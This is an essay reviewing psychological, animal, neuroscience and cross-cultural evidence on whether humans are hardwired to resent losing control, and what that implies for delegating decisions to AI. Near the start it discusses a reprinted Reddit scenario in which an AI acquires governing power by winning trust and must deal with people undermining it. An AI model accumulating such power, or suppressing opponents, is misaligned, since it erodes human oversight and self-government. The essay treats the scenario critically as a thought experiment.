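# Are humans hardwired to resent losing control? The evidence, and its bearing on resistance to delegating decisions to AI

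## The claim, its terms and the rival explanations

Delegation means giving another person or a system the authority to decide something, with or without a right to overrule the decision or take the authority back. People routinely delegate to surgeons, pilots, pension funds and parliaments, but they also hold on to decisions that somebody else would make better. Psychologists and economists have studied why for decades. One popular explanation is that humans are hardwired to resent losing control, meaning that the aversion is innate and good performance by whoever takes over does little to reduce it. This explanation implies that many people will oppose giving public decisions to AI systems, however well those systems decide.

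In March 2025, the economics blog Marginal Revolution published a short version of the forecast in *Should OneQuadrillionOwls be worried?*, which reprinted a Reddit comment. In the comment's scenario, the AI "acquires power by being effective and winning trust", not by turning on humanity. Some humans come to fear the spread of that trust and find themselves at odds with a government that is part human and part machine, and chaos follows. The commenter blames "the fickleness of the human notion of legitimacy". In this view, even if a ruler governs well, citizens may dislike it for what it is or for what it represents to them emotionally.

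This thought experiment provides no evidence, but it removes the ordinary reasons for opposing an AI ruler, such as error or malice, so any remaining opposition needs another explanation. The commenter settles on emotion too quickly. A citizen might call the AI illegitimate because nobody voted for it or because nobody can remove it, and neither complaint is about what the AI represents. The AI in the comment also faces the question of how to deal with people who try to undermine its power, and a calm person could fear its answer.

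The British mathematician Alan Turing described a related feeling in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950). He called one objection to the idea that machines could think "Heads in the Sand". It holds that the consequences would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that machines cannot do it. Turing thought that people seldom put it so openly, but that it affects most of those who consider the matter. In his view, people like to believe that humans are superior to the rest of creation, and ideally that they must be, since then there is no danger of losing their "commanding position". He did not think the argument substantial enough to refute, and wrote that "Consolation would be more appropriate".

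Turing rightly dismissed the argument that thinking machines are impossible because they would be unwelcome. His reply leaves open whether we should give an unwelcome machine authority. He also had in mind humanity's rank as a species, which can fall without a person losing any say over her own life. He expected the feeling to be strongest in intellectual people, because they value the power of thinking more highly than others do. If he was right, the strength of the feeling depends on what a person has come to value, which does not fit well with an aversion that is simply built in.

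### What the claim runs together

Control is a person's ability to affect what happens to them through their own choices. Perceived control is how much of that ability they believe they have, correctly or not. These definitions help distinguish the several situations covered by the phrase "resent losing control".

Lacking control differs from losing it. Someone who never had a say over interest rates loses no control when a central bank starts to set them with an AI model. If people have a standing need for control, lacking it should trouble them as much as losing it, but if they mind a change for the worse, only losing it should. Lacking control also doesn't reliably make people angry. *Choice, control, and animal welfare*, a review of research on animals, describes experiments in which Martin Seligman and Steven Maier repeatedly gave dogs inescapable electric shocks. When escape later became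 possible, the dogs did not try. Researchers call this learned helplessness and have since reported it in species from flies to humans. Anyone who expects a population under AI government to revolt has to explain why it would not become passive instead.

Control over one's own life also differs from power over others, which is the ability to determine what other people do or get. A decision right, meaning the recognised authority to make a given decision, may carry either or both. If a welfare office hands its benefit decisions to an AI system, the official loses power over claimants, but the claimants lose no decision right because the official was already deciding for them. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2013) quotes Adam Smith, who argued in his Glasgow lectures of the 1760s that slave holders in a democracy would never vote for abolition because they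 loved domination too much. Slave holders who resented abolition would have been resenting a loss of control in the loose sense, but few people would cite their resentment as evidence of a human need.

An experiment by Bartling and colleagues bears on which of these two things people want. One player could keep the right to make a decision or hand it to another player. The researchers separated the right's instrumental value (what it is worth because of the better outcomes it brings) from its intrinsic value (what it is worth to its holder beyond those outcomes). The intrinsic value was lowest where the two players' interests diverged most, whereas it should have risen with that divergence if people craved command over others for its own sake. The researchers suggest that people are comfortable making a decision that is also good for the other person, though they acknowledge that they cannot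 settle the explanation from their data.

Personal control also differs from collective control. Suppose a finance ministry lets an AI system set tax rates. One voter among forty million goes from having almost no influence on the rates to having none, so her personal control barely changes, but the control that voters have together shrinks. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) describes self-determination, "whether individual or collective", as a fundamental human need, but does not show that the same feeling underlies both kinds. The paper also points out that societies exist because individuals give up some freedom of choice to leaders, employers and governments in return for security and welfare. Experiments with infants, animals and lone volunteers can only test personal control. Applying their results to politics requires the further premise that people feel a loss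 to their group as a loss of their own, which needs its own evidence.

Finally, dislike, anger and political opposition are different responses. Most people dislike paying taxes but pay them anyway. Anger is directed at somebody to blame, and it pushes people to act. Political opposition means votes, lawsuits, strikes or sabotage. It takes organisation, which a trade union's lawyer can supply without being angry. The Reddit scenario goes from dislike to subversion to chaos as if each caused the next.

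### Four tests for "hardwired"

"Hardwired" is a loose term, but it can be taken to mean a disposition that develops reliably in humans without anyone teaching it. The disposition need not be present at birth, and its strength may vary from person to person, as it does with hunger. Four tests can help show whether an aversion to losing control is such a disposition, though none is conclusive, whatever its result.

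If the aversion appears before parents or schools could have taught it, instruction and ideology are poor explanations. Babies could still have learned it from experience, since by a few months old they have spent many hours finding out that kicking and crying change things. A late appearance would do little to show that the aversion is learned, because puberty also arrives late and nobody teaches it.

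Finding the aversion across cultures would rule out Western individualism as its source. It is reasonable to suspect individualism, because *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* notes that people value decision control highly "especially in Western cultures". But a universal aversion could still be learned. In every society, people who manage their own affairs tend to eat better than people who do not, so everyone might separately learn to value control. A society whose members gave up control without distress would be strong evidence against hardwiring, unless they were hiding their distress from those in charge.

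A dedicated biological mechanism for registering control and its loss would strongly support the claim. Brain activity alone is not enough, because learned preferences also have a basis in the brain. The review *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (2019) shows how hard it is to separate innate preferences from learned ones. It describes both an inherent attraction to choice and a learning process in which an action brings a better result than expected, and the surprise signal strengthens the preference for acting oneself. Both shape a person's general beliefs about control through changes in the circuits that connect the cortex to the striatum, a region deep in the brain that handles reward. Activity in those circuits during a free choice could therefore reflect an innate preference or a learned one. The absence of a dedicated mechanism would be only weak evidence against the claim,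 since an innate preference could run on general-purpose reward circuits.

The most informative of the four is whether the preference persists when control brings no benefit. If people give up control as soon as it stops benefiting them, they only wanted the benefit. There is a fair amount of evidence that they do not give it up at once. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023) cites studies in which humans, rats, pigeons and monkeys preferred having a choice to having none, and the volunteers in *The intrinsic value of choice* (2017) knowingly gave up reward to keep deciding. But a habit also persists, at least for a while, after the conditions that formed it have ended, and the 2023 study lists curiosity and the wish to explore as other reasons for seeking choice. Habit would be a much weaker explanation if the preference lasted through long experience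 of control that brought no benefit.

A disposition that passed all four tests would deserve to be called hardwired, but it would matter which disposition it was. A pigeon's preference for two keys over one could pass every test that can be run on pigeons, and this would not explain a citizen's anger at an automated ministry.

### Five explanations for the same behaviour

The oldest explanation is an innate need. In 1918 the psychologist Robert Woodworth wrote of the "pleasure of being a cause" and counted such activity as part of our "native equipment" (quoted in Ryan, Bradshaw and Deci, 2019). The idea took hold with White's *Motivation reconsidered* (1959). Experimental psychologists of the time traced behaviour to bodily drives such as hunger, and so could not explain play and exploration. Psychoanalysts concentrated on sex and aggression (Harvard University, *Robert Winthrop White*).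 White proposed that animals are also motivated to affect their surroundings, even when they have no bodily need to meet, and he called this motive effectance. Deci and Ryan built it into self-determination theory in *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000). The theory holds that all humans in all cultures have three innate psychological needs: competence (White's effectance), relatedness to other people, and autonomy. Deci and Ryan identify a need by the harm that follows when it goes unmet.

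Self-determination theory, which is usually cited to show that people need control, supports a weaker claim. Deci and Ryan use "autonomy" to mean volition, or acting in a way that one's whole self endorses, and they complain that others confuse it with independence. A patient who gladly leaves a choice to her surgeon gives up control of the choice but keeps her autonomy. Deci and Ryan also argue that power is not a basic need, because countless people live healthy lives without much of it. They think an unusually strong desire for control is probably compensatory, a sign that a person's needs have gone unmet. In their account, people do not always rebel even when a real need is thwarted, and those under control may comply, defy or give up. The theory also has rivals within psychology, including David McClelland's view that such needs are largely learned and therefore differ in strength from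 person to person.

Another explanation is what psychologists call reactance, the unpleasant, often angry state that arises when someone threatens or takes away a freedom, together with the drive to restore it. Unlike a standing need for control, reactance arises only if a person believes the freedom was hers, so somebody who never expected a say in a decision should not react when an AI system gets one. Reactance also explains the anger, which a need for control alone does not. The reaction could be innate and its triggers learned, if all humans resent losing a freedom but each society teaches them which freedoms they have.

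Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size, is a rival explanation that involves nothing specific to control. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) modelled the felt value of gaining an amount x as x^0.88 and of losing it as −2.25 · x^0.88, where 2.25 is the loss-aversion coefficient. Applied to control, this means that if gaining a decision right would feel worth 10, losing it would feel like a loss of 22.5. (These are units of felt value. In dollars, a gain of 10 feels like 7.6 and a loss of 10 like −17.1, which is the same ratio.) Someone who holds that right should therefore refuse to exchange it for an AI improvement worth 15, though she would accept if she were not loss-averse. If the handover happens anyway and she comes to see the new arrangement as normal, taking the right back would be a gain of 10 and giving up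 the improvement a loss of 33.75, so she should then oppose reversing the change. This is nearly the opposite of the Reddit scenario, in which the trouble starts after the AI has won trust.

The coefficient itself is open to some doubt. It is the median from 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford, who were paid a flat fee to choose between money gambles. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.820 to 2.102. That would make the loss in the example 19.6. The earlier working paper, *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021), reported a median of 1.69 and cited an older, narrower meta-analysis that found only 1.31. At 1.31, giving up the right counts as a loss of 13.1, and the person in the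 example hands it over. In three representative surveys of the US population, with 3,000 respondents in all, about half were willing to take gambles with a possible loss and a negative expected value, so loss aversion may be far from universal.

Applying any of these numbers to decision rights is an assumption. Brown and colleagues left out studies that compare what people would pay for a thing with what they would demand to part with it, which are the studies most similar to giving up a right. Bartling and colleagues also point out that loss aversion multiplies an existing value. If a decision right is worth nothing to its holder, multiplying that value by 2.25 still gives zero. They also used separate gambles to measure loss aversion in their own volunteers, and it did not correlate with the intrinsic value the volunteers put on decision rights.

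A learned habit would explain much of the same behaviour with fewer assumptions. Control is usually useful. A child who reaches for the cup gets the drink, an adult who checks the bill catches the mistake, and after thousands of such experiences people prefer to decide for themselves even where they gain nothing by it. *Choice, control, and animal welfare* summarises an evolutionary proposal by Lauren Leotti and colleagues that control improves an animal's chances of survival, so that a liking for choice evolved into a biological imperative. Both explanations start from the usefulness of control, but they differ on whether the preference comes from individual learning or natural selection. The difference matters for delegation because an individual can learn again. If resistance is a habit, it should be weaker in people whose own decisions have served them badly, and it should fade as people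 see a delegate do well. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* gives some support to the first prediction, since it reports that ineffective decision-makers gave up their freedom of choice to coercive leaders for economic security.

The remaining explanation is that people dislike being dominated by others. They may grieve over losing control to weather, illness or chance, but they seldom resent it as they resent a boss. On this account, they object to someone having the power to interfere with them at will. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm has argued for such a disposition from the study of small-scale societies. It is easy to mistake for the need for autonomy. Bartling and colleagues describe autonomy as "the absence of being controlled", which is closer to freedom from domination than to Deci and Ryan's idea of volition. People would object even to a skilled and kind ruler,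 because the ruler could still interfere at will. Whether the objection extends to AI systems depends on whether people think they are submitting to a tool with no will of its own or to the company or ministry that runs it.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and loss aversion in particular could strengthen a feeling that comes from any of the others. Researchers can tell them apart by changing the delegate or the terms of the handover. For example, a machine and a human who take over the same decision remove the same amount of control, so if people resist the machine more when both are equally competent, the loss of control cannot explain the difference. Algorithm aversion, which means choosing a human's judgement over an algorithm's despite knowing that the algorithm does at least as well, may have little to do with control.

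The table sets out what each explanation would lead one to expect. Each cell changes one thing and leaves the rest as it was.

| Explanation | The delegate is competent | The delegate is a machine | People can reverse the handover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innate need for control | Resistance remains, because better outcomes do not meet the need. On Deci and Ryan's version it disappears if people endorse the handover. | No different from a human of equal ability. | Weaker, since people keep some control, but the everyday loss still hurts. |
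| Reactance | Resistance remains if someone imposes the handover. | Much the same, since the freedom has gone either way. | Much weaker, because the freedom is only on loan. |
| Loss aversion | Resistance ends once the improvement outweighs the enlarged loss. | No different from a human of equal ability. | Weaker at the start. Once people have adapted, few want to reverse it. |
| Learned habit | Strong at first, then fading as people see good results. | Stronger at first if people have little experience of machines, then fading in the same way. | Weaker, and a trial period speeds up the relearning. |
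| Dislike of domination | Resistance remains, and may grow if competence makes the delegate harder to remove. | Weaker if people see a mere tool. As strong as ever if they see its operators as rulers. | Much weaker, provided that people can really use the right to take the decision back. |

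## Infants, animals and the brain

If resentment at losing control is innate, it should appear in babies before anyone has taught it to them. Lewis, Alessandri and Sullivan (1990) came close to testing this in *Violation of Expectancy, Loss of Control, and Anger Expressions in Young Infants*, with 80 infants, 20 each at two, four, six and eight months old. For 48 of them, pulling a ribbon switched on a picture and sound. The other 32 also got a picture and sound, but nothing they did affected it. Once the first group had learned the connection, the researchers made the ribbon stop working, a step psychologists call extinction.

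The researchers coded the babies' faces with the Maximally Discriminative Facial Movement Coding System (MAX), which matches combinations of facial movements to emotions. While the ribbon worked, the babies in control showed more interest and joy than the others, and when it stopped working they showed more anger. Anger was closely associated with pulling. Alessandri, Sullivan and Lewis report in a companion paper, *Violation of Expectancy and Frustration in Early Infancy*, that pulling increased after the disconnection at every age, even among two-month-olds. Not every baby reacted the same way, however.

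Alessandri and colleagues call the second group yoked, meaning that each baby in it got the show on a schedule set by a baby who was pulling. The yoked babies also lost the show when it ended, but they were less angry, so losing the picture cannot be the whole cause of the other babies' anger. It might still be a large part of the cause, because the babies in control had enjoyed the show more and so had more to miss.

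A cleaner test would remove the control and leave the reward. *From helplessness to controllability* (Baratta, Seligman and Maier, 2023) defines an animal as having some control over an outcome only if at least one thing it could do makes the outcome more or less likely than not doing it. For a baby with a working ribbon, the probability of the picture appearing is close to 1 if the baby acts and close to 0 if it does not. Extinction makes both probabilities 0. An experimenter could instead show the picture regardless of what the baby does, so that both probabilities are, for instance, 0.5, and the baby still gets the picture but has no control over it.

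*Anger, sad, and blended expressions to contingency disruption in young infants* (Sullivan, 2018) compared two ways of losing control in babies of 17 to 23 weeks. Both groups first controlled when pictures appeared. The pictures then stopped for one group and came regardless of what the babies did for the other. The difference Sullivan reports between the groups was in sad expressions. If the babies' anger did not depend on whether the pictures kept coming, losing control explains it better than losing the reward. This is the most favourable result in the infant research for the claim that humans are hardwired to resent losing control. However, it rests on the absence of a reported difference in anger, which is weaker evidence than a positive finding of equal anger.

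Even so, "resentment" is a strong word for what these babies showed. *A framework for infants' emerging affect-cognition interface* (2026) places the first judgements of control at three to six months, when a baby can tell whether a thing responds to her, and holds that anger typically arises when something blocks a goal-directed action. On this account, the baby wants the picture and is angry at the obstacle. The anger is useful because it makes her pull harder, which sometimes frees a stuck toy. She need not value control for its own sake or blame anybody, whereas an adult who resents losing control usually blames someone.

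Some developmental psychologists also doubt that infant faces express separate emotions, an assumption MAX coding relies on. If they are right, a face coded as angry may show only general distress. The extra pulling is harder to dismiss because measuring it doesn't require interpreting a face.

Many infants in Tajikistan spend most of their early months with their limbs bound in a cradle called a gahvora, so they offer a partial test of how much such reactions depend on earlier experience of moving. In *Effects of Gahvora Cradling on Learning, Motor Behavior, and Expression of Affect* (2026), researchers laid three-month-olds with this history on the floor and ran a ribbon from one ankle to a mobile overhead. Over three blocks of practice the babies kicked more and more, and more with the tied leg than with the free one. They kept kicking after the researchers removed the connection, and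 they expressed frustration. The response evidently does not require long hours of moving freely. But these babies could presumably still cry and bring an adult, so they had some experience of having an effect.

### Less tidy results with young children

Babies do not always protest when their actions stop having an effect. In *Infant Vocal Behavior During Contingent Vocal Imitation and Its Interruption* (2026), infants heard imitations of their own sounds, and then the imitation stopped. They showed no clear extinction burst, the spurt of extra effort that often follows when a reward stops coming. The paper suggests that the babies may have had too little time to learn the connection, and cites another experiment in which 20 minutes with a responsive adult was enough to produce a burst. It also discusses the "still-face" experiment, in which a mother freezes her expression and stops responding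 to her baby. Babies who call out more when this happens are probably reacting to a breach of what they have learned to expect from months of dealing with people, so their protest may well be learned even though it appears early.

Cushing (1987), in *Choice responding in infants and preschoolers*, tested whether young children would choose control. Children aged 12 to 51 months picked repeatedly between two panels that showed slides of cartoon and storybook characters. The slides depended on the child's presses with one panel but not the other. The children showed no preference and pressed both panels at about the same rate. Cushing suggests several flaws in the method that could explain this, including that the children may not have been able to tell the two arrangements apart. Cushing also questioned earlier reports that babies enjoy control, because a baby who controls a picture also sets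 its rate and rhythm, and may simply like the resulting show better. Yoking mostly solves this problem, because the baby with control and the baby without it see the same sequence.

*Control, warning signals, and distress in infancy* found a clearer result with a potentially frightening toy. It compared two ways of making the toy less frightening for 66 one-year-olds: letting them switch it on and giving them a signal before it started. Control made both boys and girls more willing to approach the toy, though it reduced fear only in the boys. The signal made neither sex more willing to approach, and it made the girls more afraid. The benefit of control therefore wasn't only that the children knew what was coming. However, the study tested gaining control over a threat, which is rather different from an adult giving up control of a task, such as a tax return, to a machine.

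### Animals that prefer to choose

With animals, researchers can run many trials and match the rewards closely. *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* describes the usual test, which has two stages. The animal first picks between a free branch, which leads to two options, and a forced branch, which leads to one. The food at the end is the same. If the animal picks the free branch more often than chance would predict, it prefers choice itself, or something that comes with choice.

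The psychologist Charles Catania (1975), in *Freedom and Knowledge*, found that pigeons pecked more for access to a free choice between keys than for access to a forced choice. Western individualism is unlikely to explain this preference in pigeons. But natural selection could favour keeping two sources of food open simply because the bird still has one if a rival takes the other. The pigeons would then have an innate preference for spare options, which is much narrower than a need for control.

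*Choice, control, and animal welfare* describes work with capuchin and rhesus monkeys in which Bonnie Perdue and colleagues removed more of the possible benefits of choosing. The monkeys could select one icon on a screen to decide the order of a set of tasks themselves, or another to let the computer decide. They preferred to decide themselves. To test whether they simply liked their own order better, the researchers had the computer assign the order that the monkey had previously picked. The monkeys still preferred the icon that let them decide.

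The monkeys were in effect declining a delegate that knew what they wanted and did it, so this is the animal experiment closest to a person being offered a competent AI system. But the monkeys lost no reward by declining, so we can't tell from the experiment whether they would have accepted a worse outcome to keep choosing. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* cites studies in which animals and humans preferred a choice that took more effort and brought nothing better, so the preference can outweigh a small disadvantage. The monkeys may also have learned from years of laboratory work that choosing brings rewards.

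A second experiment, by Perdue and Brown, tested how capuchins respond to losing options. The monkeys chose between two icons that differed in risk but gave the same reward overall. Whenever a monkey chose one icon, the other shrank, and it disappeared if neglected for long enough. Monkeys periodically chose the icon they liked less, apparently to keep it from vanishing. This is closer to an aversion to losing control than a simple preference for choice is, because the monkeys acted to prevent a loss. But the monkeys were protecting an option, and we do not know whether the prospect of losing it upset them.

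### The dispute over loss-averse capuchins

Loss aversion would explain some of this behaviour even without a need for control, and evidence of it in monkeys would suggest that it is evolutionarily old and unlearned. In *How Basic Are Behavioral Biases?* (2006), Keith Chen, Venkat Lakshminarayanan and Laurie Santos taught capuchins to trade tokens for pieces of apple. One experimenter showed the monkey one piece and half the time added a second. Another showed two pieces and half the time took one away. Both gave 1.5 pieces on average, but the monkeys preferred to trade with the one who sometimes added a piece.

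Prospect theory predicts this if the monkey treats what it first sees as its starting point. If gaining one piece feels worth 1, losing one feels worth −2.25, using Tversky and Kahneman's coefficient. Dealing with the first experimenter is then worth ½ × 1 = 0.5 on average, and dealing with the second is worth ½ × (−2.25) = −1.125, even though the monkey eats the same amount of apple in both cases.

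Alan Silberberg and colleagues (2008), in *On Loss Aversion in Capuchin Monkeys*, attributed the result to a difference between the two trades in how long the monkey had to wait for its food. Animals generally prefer food sooner, and the team's own experiments with monkeys and humans produced results that fitted this explanation. If the delay explains the result, the original experiment provides no evidence of loss aversion.

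*Endowment effect in capuchin monkeys* (2008), from the same group as the original experiment, tested for the endowment effect, a tendency to demand more for a thing one owns than one would give to get it. Each of five monkeys first received 12 tokens to spend on fruit discs or pieces of cereal. Together they spent exactly half of their 60 tokens on each food, and no monkey spent more than seven on either. The researchers then gave the monkeys one of these equally liked foods and offered to swap it for the other. The monkeys demanded far more than an equal amount in exchange, and the researchers report that neither timing nor the trouble of trading explains this.

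Silberberg's objection therefore weakens the first experiment more than the general idea. Still, five capuchins is a very small sample, and capuchins do not share every human bias about value. In *Capuchin monkeys do not show human-like pricing effects* (2014), the monkeys bought the cheaper good when they had to pay, but when both were free they did not favour the expensive one, which people often do. Research on the Hadza, a foraging people in Tanzania, suggests that even among humans the endowment effect may depend on experience.

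The monkeys in these trading experiments lost some apple or refused to part with cereal, and none of the experiments tested the loss of a decision. If capuchins do turn out to be loss-averse, part of people's resistance to delegating decisions to AI may come from an innate aversion to loss rather than a need for control.

### Choice and the reward system

The most quoted evidence that control is a biological need comes from brain imaging. In *The Inherent Reward of Choice*, Lauren Leotti and Mauricio Delgado (2011) scanned volunteers' brains during a simple game for money. On each trial, a cue told the volunteer whether she could pick one of two keys or had to press the one the computer selected. The average reward was the same either way. Yet the cue that announced a choice produced more activity in the striatum, and the volunteers liked it better. This happened before they had won anything,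 so the money itself cannot explain the difference.

A year earlier, in *Born to Choose* (2010), Leotti, Sheena Iyengar and Kevin Ochsner had argued that the need for control is biological. They cited animals' preference for choice, the harm to animals and people when they lose control over their surroundings, and the overlap between the brain regions involved in choosing and those that handle reward. They reasoned that if choosing activates regions that also respond to food, evolution may have made choice attractive for its own sake.

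Activity in the striatum is not enough to show that people are born valuing control. The striatum also responds to money, whose value people have to learn. A cue that has often preceded something good comes to activate the same circuits as the good thing itself. In ordinary life, having a choice often precedes something good, so the announcement of a choice could have acquired its value through years of experience. Leotti and Delgado equalised the rewards in the scanner, but they could not control for what the volunteers had learned beforehand. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* says only that an inherent value of choice "could support" a natural drive to seek control.

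Choosing also demands more attention than obeying an instruction and may be more interesting, and these differences have little to do with control. The reward response may also vary with a person's beliefs. *Internal control beliefs shape positive affect and associated neural dynamics* (2020) links pleasure at outcomes, and the accompanying brain activity, to how strongly people believe that their own actions determine what happens to them. Such beliefs could come from experience or temperament.

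Even if the pleasure is innate, it is pleasure at the prospect of a choice, which does not by itself show that anger at losing one is innate too. Most people enjoy music, for example, but very few get angry when the radio goes off. A scan that compares "you choose" with "the computer chooses" can show that people find the first more attractive, but not whether they find the second unpleasant or merely dull.

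### How learned helplessness turned round

Research on learned helplessness examines the harmful effects of having no control, and researchers reversed its main conclusion after almost fifty years. The work began by accident in Richard Solomon's laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania in the 1960s, when the graduate students Russell Leaf and Bruce Overmier gave dogs 64 pairings of a tone with an electric shock. Later they put the dogs in a shuttlebox, where an animal can stop a shock by jumping over a low barrier. Dogs usually learn this very easily, but most of these dogs never did. Overmier and Seligman then left out the tone and got the same failure, so the shocks alone were enough to cause it.

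Seligman and Maier next separated the effect of the shocks from the effect of having no control over them. Dogs in one group could end each shock by pressing a panel. Each dog in a second group was paired with a dog in the first, and its shocks started and stopped at the same times as its partner's, whatever it did. A third group got no shocks. In the shuttlebox, only dogs in the second group failed to learn. They had received the same shocks as their partners, so the difference had to come from control.

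According to the original theory, these dogs had correctly learned that a shock was equally likely to end whether they acted or not. They expected this to continue, so they had little reason to try, and their expectation made it harder to learn that jumping now worked. This is why the effect is called learned helplessness. To look for it in people, researchers exposed them to loud noise or gave them unsolvable anagrams. Some rodents are resilient to the effect, as *Animal models of major depression* (2019) points out.

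Some of the results never fitted the theory. The passivity lasted only two or three days, which is short for a learned expectation. Inescapable shock also made animals eat less, sleep badly and fight less, which the theory was not designed to explain. And Maier and Seligman had assumed that the animals without control were the ones that had learned something important. According to Baratta and colleagues, who include Maier and Seligman, the two had not considered that the animals with control might have learned the crucial lesson.

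Later experiments on rats examined how the brain produces the effect. One rat can stop each shock to its tail by turning a wheel with its front paws. A second, "yoked" rat receives the same shocks, but its wheel does nothing. Prolonged shock strongly activates serotonin-releasing nerve cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small structure in the brainstem. The serotonin increases fear in some of the regions these cells reach and suppresses escape in others. When researchers destroyed the nucleus, or blocked its activity during the shocks, the rats did not later become passive. When they activated it with drugs and gave no shocks, the rats behaved as if they had received inescapable shocks.

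But the dorsal raphe nucleus has only about 30,000 neurons in a rat, and it lacks the inputs about touch and movement needed to detect whether turning a wheel stops a shock. The medial prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, detects this instead. When the rat's action ends the shock, the cortex inhibits the dorsal raphe nucleus, and the rat does not become passive. Learning this once also changes how the cortex responds to later shocks. This explains an early finding that Seligman and Maier called immunisation, in which animals that had first had control did not become helpless when they later met inescapable shocks.

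Maier and Seligman reversed their theory in *Learned Helplessness at Fifty* (2016). They concluded that passivity is the unlearned response to prolonged adversity, and that animals learn they have control if they get the chance. Studies of humans partly support this. *Anticipating control over aversive stimuli is mediated by the medial prefrontal cortex* (2021) linked the expectation of control to the medial prefrontal cortex in healthy adults. In *Learned helplessness and learned controllability*, Tafet and Ortiz Alonso (2025) review evidence that perceived control is associated with more activity in parts of the prefrontal cortex and less in the dorsal raphe nucleus, as in the rats. They also report more activity in the ventral striatum, which fits the imaging studies of choice.

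### What the reversal does to the claim

The old theory better supported the idea that humans are hardwired to resent losing control. It held that animals detect when they have no control and have a lasting bad reaction to it. In the revised theory, the brain detects the presence of control. Its absence triggers no separate reaction, and the shocks do damage because nothing restrains the brainstem's response. This mechanism matters a great deal to the "hardwired" question because it detects control and has effects of its own. But learning what follows from what is largely a job of the cortex in general, so it is too early to call the mechanism dedicated to control. Most of the studies have also used male rats.

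The reaction is still passivity, not the predicted revolt. Even passivity might not follow under a good AI government, because adversity triggers it, and people who live well under automated decisions are not experiencing anything equivalent to tail shocks.

Having control does not make adversity pleasant, either. Baratta and colleagues list effects of shock that were the same whether or not the rat could stop it, including the release of stress hormones, the loss of interest in sugar water and the fall in daily running. They conclude that control changes only the behaviour that certain circuits govern. A general need for control ought to have wider effects, although a need might be real without affecting hormones.

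Of these findings, immunisation best supports the idea of hardwired resistance. An animal that has had control and then loses it keeps trying, unlike one that never had any, much as the babies kept pulling the ribbon after it stopped working. This partly explains why a population used to running its own affairs might resist a takeover rather than become passive. But persistence is not the same as resentment, and in both cases the animal or baby is trying to get something that is still worth having.

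The infant and animal studies make it hard to maintain that adults like control only because their culture has told them to. Control is rewarding within months of birth, and several species seek it when it brings no extra reward. But the studies don't show that adults resent every loss of control. Infants and animals cannot report resentment, and nobody in the infant and helplessness experiments offered the subject a better result in return for giving up control. The babies either lost the picture or kept the same one, and the rats that could not control their shocks received no milder ones. Perdue's monkeys came closest to such an offer, but the computer that chose for them did exactly what they would have done, so it never got them a better result.

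## Cultures and small-scale societies

Perdue's monkeys preferred to order their own tasks even when the computer would have chosen the same order. Iyengar and Lepper (1999), in *Rethinking the Value of Choice*, gave children similar alternatives and found that the result depended on the children's background and on who chose for them. In one of their two experiments, described in Stanford Magazine's *Planet Cardinal*, Anglo-American and Asian-American children aged seven to nine did a learning activity that they, their mothers or the experimenter had picked.

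The children solved anagrams. In her 2010 lecture *The Art of Choosing*, Iyengar said that the Anglo-American children solved two and a half times as many when they chose the puzzles themselves as when anyone else chose, including their mothers. The Asian-American children solved the most when they believed their mothers had chosen, fewer when they chose for themselves, and the fewest when the experimenter chose. Differences between the puzzles cannot explain this, because the researchers never actually asked the mothers and gave the other children the same puzzles the self-choosers had picked. In the other experiment, choices by classmates also motivated the Asian-American children, but choices by pupils at another school did not.

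Like the Anglo-American children, the Asian-American children did worse when a stranger chose than when they chose for themselves, so they were not indifferent to control. To explain the difference between the two groups, Hernandez and Iyengar propose in *What Drives Whom?* that people from cultures that stress independence locate agency, the power to act and bring things about, in the individual, while people from cultures that stress interdependence locate it more in the group. On this view, a child may not feel that she has lost anything when her mother picks the puzzle.

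*Who Makes the Choice?* (Bao and Lam, 2008), the closest thing to a replication, found that Chinese children were on average more motivated by their own choice, the opposite of the Asian-American result. Hong Kong fifth-graders did word searches in Chinese. Some picked the theme, and the researchers told others that their mothers, or in a later experiment their teachers, had picked it. Those who chose for themselves rated their motivation at 5.00 out of 6, against 4.32 for a mother's choice, and at 4.96 against 4.00 for a teacher's. They also found more words, 16.1 against 13.5 in the mother experiment and 16.7 against 12.8 in the teacher experiment.

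However, the average combines two groups of children. Those who felt close to the mother or teacher were about equally motivated whether they or the adult chose, while the rest were clearly more motivated by their own choice. Bao and Lam saw the same pattern in 56 children taking real after-school courses, some of which their mothers had picked. Closeness did not reliably remove the advantage of choosing for oneself in the number of words found, but with about 50 children per experiment, the researchers could easily have missed such an effect.

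The two word-search experiments have a serious weakness, since each put one whole class in each condition, and one class may have been keener than the other. Bao and Lam also told the children without a choice that other pupils had chosen for themselves, which may have made them feel deprived. Closeness alone cannot explain Iyengar and Lepper's findings, because most of the Anglo-American children were presumably close to their mothers too, yet they were still less motivated when their mothers chose for them.

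### Choice and autonomy

Self-determination theory offers a way to reconcile these results with a universal need, because the autonomy it calls a need is endorsement rather than choice. Bao and Lam tested the distinction by asking 99 pupils why they worked in their teacher's class. They scored the answers, each on a scale from 1 to 6, with a standard index:

autonomy = 2 × enjoyment + 1 × seeing the work as important − 1 × wanting to look good − 2 × external pressure

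A pupil who scores 5, 5, 3 and 2 on the four reasons gets 10 + 5 − 3 − 4 = 8. One who scores 2, 4, 4 and 5 gets 4 + 4 − 4 − 10 = −6. Pupils with higher scores reported more effort, whether or not they felt close to the teacher. Choice had mattered mainly to children who were not close to the chooser, so choice and autonomy appear to be different things.

Valery Chirkov, Richard Ryan and colleagues (2003) asked 559 people in South Korea, Russia, Turkey and the United States why they would follow various cultural practices. In all four countries, people who endorsed their reasons for following the practices reported greater well-being than people who felt pressured into them. Beiwen Chen and colleagues (2015) surveyed students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States. In every country, students whose need for autonomy was satisfied reported greater well-being, largely regardless of how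 much autonomy they said they wanted.

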